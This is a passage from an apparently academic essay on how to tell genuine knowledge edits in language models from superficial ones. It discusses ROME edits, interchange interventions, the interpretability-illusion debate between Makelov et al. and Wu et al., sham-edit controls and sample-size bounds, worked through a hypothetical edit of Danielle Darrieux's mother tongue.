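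The comparison is loose, because whether cheating is acceptable is a value judgement and Darrieux's mother tongue is a fact. The experiment also used only one model, and the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour by discussing it so much. Still, researchers could adapt the idea to ordinary edits by changing Darrieux's mother tongue to English, then training the model on texts that describe an invented film prize open only to native English speakers but don't mention her. If the model had learned the new fact the way it learned facts in pretraining, it should treat her as eligible about as reliably as it does actresses whose first language really was English.

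## What evidence from inside the model would tell a genuine edit from a superficial one?

Like most of the tests described so far, the film-prize experiment would judge an edit by the model's answers. One argument is that answers alone can't show that an edit is genuine, because nobody understands well enough how a model produces them.

### The argument from opacity

1. To say that a model knows or believes something is partly to say something about its internal states.
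2. The model's answers to the tested prompts are compatible with many different internal states.
3. Nobody understands the mechanism well enough to work out which of those states the model is in.
4. Therefore, present tests cannot certify that an edit is genuine.

Dispositionalists deny that belief is partly a matter of internal states, but they can accept a slightly different version of the argument. A belief should affect behaviour in many situations, including the answers to countless questions nobody has asked, and the tested answers don't determine the untested ones.

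The best-supported claim is that a model's answers do not show which internal states produced them. It follows from the non-identifiability argument, and Guo and colleagues found models that gave the new answer while a probe still detected the original one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a basic limit on any attempt to explain a system from its inputs and outputs.

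Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network and lack only a faithful description that people can follow. Partial descriptions of factual recall exist, and to judge an edit, researchers only need to understand enough to rule out the main ways it could be superficial.

Even so, if a model fails with an edited fact where it succeeds with comparable pretrained facts, the edit is superficial in at least that respect, whatever the mechanism. The argument also applies to ordinary training, since nobody could certify that the unedited model knows Darrieux spoke French. This is another reason to compare edited facts with pretrained ones.

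### Would enough questions settle it?

One objection to requiring evidence from inside the model is that we judge what people know by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. If an edited model answered thousands of varied questions correctly, further evidence might seem unnecessary. Statistics partly support this objection. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from those that users ask about Darrieux, and the model answers them all correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such questions.

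However, this guarantee covers only the kinds of question in the pool, and it doesn't extend to the model after further training. Wen and Zhang found that edited answers could disappear sooner than pretrained answers that had started out less probable.

An editor may also have tuned the edit to the tests. ROME directly raises the probability that the efficacy score measures, and developers choose layers and settings partly by how the edits score on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. This makes good scores less convincing, just as a person's good answers are less convincing if they saw the exam paper beforehand, because we can no longer assume that they learned the subject in the usual way.

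Writing new questions after the edit largely solves the problem of edits being tuned to the test, but a tester can still ask only a finite number of questions. Evidence from inside the model can give the tester a reason to expect that untested answers will resemble the tested ones. That is useful even to someone who thinks belief is purely a matter of behaviour.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues provide a formal way to test a claim about what happens inside a network. The researcher writes the claim as a simple algorithm with named variables, then specifies which parts of the network are supposed to carry each variable. This correspondence is called an alignment. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network.

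The changes are usually interchange interventions, a systematic form of activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input but sets one part of the network to the value that part takes on another input, the source. They then make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

In one example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm for this task checks each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. For the base input triangle–triangle, triangle–square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input square–triangle, triangle–triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If the researcher copies only this result into the base run, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm answers "true". In a network that Geiger and colleagues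 built by hand, four neurons carry the result for the first pair, and copying their activations from the source run into the base run changes the network's answer in the same way.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{out}_{\text{network}}(i) = \mathrm{out}_{\text{algorithm}}(\omega(i))\,\big]\Big]$$

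Here $i$ is a swap in the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching swap in the algorithm. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same kind of swap to test hypotheses about language models. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and others, learns a rotation of the network's vectors and swaps only some of the rotated directions, so the variables don't have to correspond to individual neurons.

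For the Darrieux edit, the algorithm could look up a person's mother tongue, store it in a variable and use it to answer other questions. Given "The word for dog in Marlene Dietrich's mother tongue is", it sets the variable to German and answers "Hund". If a researcher replaces that value with the one from a prompt about Darrieux, the algorithm should answer "chien" before the edit and "dog" after it. The edited model passes if swapping the corresponding internal vectors also produces "dog". If it produces "English", the vector seems to make the word "English" more likely without representing a language the model can use in further steps. An edited model studied by Yao and colleagues made a similar mistake when it gave "China" as the name of a currency.

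### Four tests and their controls

Swaps are one of four kinds of evidence that would help to separate genuine edits from superficial ones:

- *Shared components.* The model recalls the new fact using the same attention heads and MLP layers as comparable pretrained facts.
- *Swaps.* Moving the representation of the new fact into another prompt changes the answer as it does for pretrained facts.
- *Recovery.* The original answer is no easier to bring back than an answer the model never learned.
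- *Prediction.* An account of the mechanism predicts where the edit will fail before anyone tests it.

Comparing components requires a control group of pretrained facts of about the same frequency. Even two pretrained facts won't use exactly the same components, and a model may recall a famous fact differently from an obscure one. A researcher could therefore start with English-speaking actresses who appear in the training text about as often as Darrieux. Suppose the facts about any two of them share about 70% of their most important components. The edited fact about Darrieux would fit in if it shared 65% with them, but not if it shared only 20%. The researcher has to measure which components matter rather than infer them from where the edit worked, because Wang and Veitch found that edits can work at random locations.

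ROME edits to GPT-2 XL would probably do badly in this comparison, since Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer contributes far more to the answer than normal. This alone wouldn't make the edits superficial, because a model might use a fact well even if it produces the answer in an unusual way.

Swaps need a control edit with a randomly chosen object, because the prompt is in English and a confused model might answer "dog" by default. The researcher can use the same editing method to make Darrieux's mother tongue Finnish, and the swap should then produce "koira". If it still produces "dog", the edit was not the reason for the earlier success. The researcher also needs to try swaps from people the model learned were English speakers during pretraining, because even swaps of pretrained facts sometimes fail.

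To test recovery, researchers could count how many training steps it takes to restore "French" and how many to install "German". But Darrieux has a French name and made many French films, so a model with no trace of the old fact could still learn "French" faster. A true edit is a useful control. If the unedited model wrongly gives French as an English actress's mother tongue and an editor corrects it, most of the model's other information about her should favour English. If "French" still comes back faster than "German", the old answer has probably left a trace. Holmov and colleagues used false edits, so their masks can't distinguish a stored answer from one that the model works out again.

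ROME already allows some prediction, because its formula gives the share $\alpha$ of the edit that a prompt will receive. A researcher could calculate $\alpha$ for 200 questions about Darrieux and predict that the model will fail on the 40 with the lowest values. The researcher would also need to ask the unedited model the same questions about pretrained facts, because otherwise an account that merely picked out hard questions would look successful. This test is mainly of the explanation. An account that correctly predicts many failures is a good account of a superficial edit. It would support a genuine edit only if it correctly predicted few failures beyond those that occur with pretrained facts.

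### How a successful swap can mislead

A swap can succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to follow by hand. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and combines them again:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\rightarrow\; 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

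$h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. The number reaches the output only through $h_3$.

Now run the network on 1 and patch in part of a run on 5. A patch along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the hidden vector $h$ to

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h'$ is the hidden vector from the other run. Choosing $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, changes $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the researcher had swapped the number itself. But $h_3$ is still 1. The patch has used the difference in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which plays no part in normal runs.

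Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer that carries the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Patching all of the layer's activations slightly increased the preference. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the relevant attention heads can't read made much less difference. Patching the full direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and patching it without that part reduced the preference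 by 127.5%.

They also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching could change the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. These patches are closely related to knowledge edits. If a rank-one edit adds $ab^T$ to an MLP matrix $W$, it changes the output for an activation vector $x$ by

$$(b \cdot x)\,a$$

while a patch from $x'$ changes it by

$$(v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv$$

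A ROME edit and an activation patch both add a fixed vector, scaled by how far the activations point in one direction. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with a slightly more general form of patch, and the two agreed closely in layers 20 to 35. The patches almost completely stopped working when the part that can't affect the layer's output was removed. A ROME edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route through a layer that played no part in recalling the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

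Makelov and colleagues don't consider such edits spurious, since an edit is supposed to change the model. They think it is a mistake to infer that the edited layer had stored the fact. After the edit, the new route is part of the model and operates whenever the prompt mentions Darrieux. A swap may correctly show that the edited model uses this route, but only a comparison with pretrained facts can show whether the route is unusual.

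### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They apply the same check to $h_3$, the value that carries the number through the small network. Part of this direction also has no effect on the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 cancel out. When they remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the correct direction would fail the check.

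This calculation depends on the direction's length, which Wu and colleagues don't restore after removing part of the direction. They expect that restoring it, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the result even worse. But if we rescale the remaining direction to length 1, the patch gives 5, so the check accepts $h_3$. It also accepts the misleading mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so this network is too small to show whether the check works. Wu and colleagues are still right, more generally, that a direction isn't suspicious merely because it has an ineffective part, since the vectors a model really uses will usually vary partly in directions that the next step ignores.

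They also regard the result in GPT-2 Small as a failure to find anything, because the misleading direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. For comparison, they cite accuracies of around 85% in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied Alpaca, a larger model. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that moves the model halfway to a different answer still matters.

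The criticism of the experiment on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. ROME has the same weakness by design, because it fits its new value to one fact. To avoid repeating the problem when testing a ROME edit, researchers could find a direction for mother tongues using pretrained facts, check it on other pretrained facts, and only then apply it to Darrieux. Makelov and colleagues' advice to look in the residual stream and check more than the final answer would also help.

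The alignment must not be too flexible either. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated alignment can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with two names using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Their proof doesn't apply if the alignment has to be linear, but linear alignments can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers.

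### Ruling out chance and rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running interpretability methods on systems that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis indicated that parts of its brain responded to the people's emotions.

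A sham edit, which makes a random change of the same size to the same matrix, can serve as a control for a real edit. If researchers search for a direction that makes the swap produce "dog", they should search equally hard in 20 models with sham edits. If the search works better in the model with the real edit than in all 20 others, the search alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a real edit that was no different from the shams would come first only about once in 21 times.

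Even with evidence from inside the model, incompatible explanations can all pass the same intervention test, because several routes may each be enough to produce an answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that passes and looking for interventions for which they predict different results. For example, one explanation might be that the edit changed the mother tongue the model looks up, and another that it only strengthened the word "English". Both predict the answer to the edited prompt, but only the first predicts "dog" after the swap.

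Researchers also need enough swaps to trust the result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that they first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers, then give a confidence interval for the result. In the simplest method, the number of swaps needed to estimate an average score to within $\varepsilon$, with an error probability of $\delta$, is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

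Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence therefore takes 738 swaps, provided the researcher fixes the number in advance. Asiaee also gives confidence intervals that remain valid if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. In his experiments, the most efficient version reduced the resources needed for such checks by a factor of 10 to 30.

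Researchers can search for failures without distorting the average if they weight each question to correct for how often they chose it. Suppose questions about childhood make up 10% of the questions a claim covers, but a researcher makes them half of the test because the edited model often gets them wrong. If the model fails on 60% of those and 5% of the others, its unweighted failure rate is 32.5%, and its weighted failure rate is 10.5%. The result still applies only to the stated range of questions, so choosing a narrow range can make an edit look better than it is.

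### Applying the tests to Darrieux

The results in this table are hypothetical. They show what would count for or against the edit from French to English if the controls came out as expected.

| Test | Evidence for a genuine edit | Evidence for a superficial edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Darrieux shares about as many components with matched English-speaking actresses as they share with one another | Most of the support for "English" comes from the edited layer, which matters little for the other actresses |
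| Swaps | The swap into the Dietrich prompt gives "dog" about as often as swaps from the other actresses do, and "koira" after the Finnish edit | The swap gives "English", leaves "Hund" unchanged, or gives "dog" even after the Finnish edit |
| Recovery | "French" takes about as much training to bring back as "German" takes to install | "French" returns much sooner, and the old answer also returns quickly after a true edit |
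| Prediction | The account predicts few failures beyond those of pretrained facts, and new questions confirm this | The account correctly predicts many failures that pretrained facts don't share |

The tests could disagree. If the swaps succeed but the components differ, the model can use the new fact in further steps, although it does so in an unusual way. The edit would be closer to genuine than superficial, but researchers should check whether it survives later training. If the components match but the swaps fail, the comparison of components is probably too coarse. In the Intel example, the same attention head returned different words before and after the ROME edit, so knowing which head was active wouldn't reveal what it returned.

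A quick return of "French" is weaker evidence against the edit than failed swaps, because a model can retain a trace of the old answer without using it. Failed swaps are strong evidence only if the same direction works for the matched actresses. If it doesn't, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction.

Successful predictions would be the strongest answer to the argument from opacity. They require only an account of how the model uses the edited fact, not a complete theory of how Transformers work. The account would be much more convincing if it correctly predicted the model's answers to several hundred new questions, including some from a person trying to make the edit fail.
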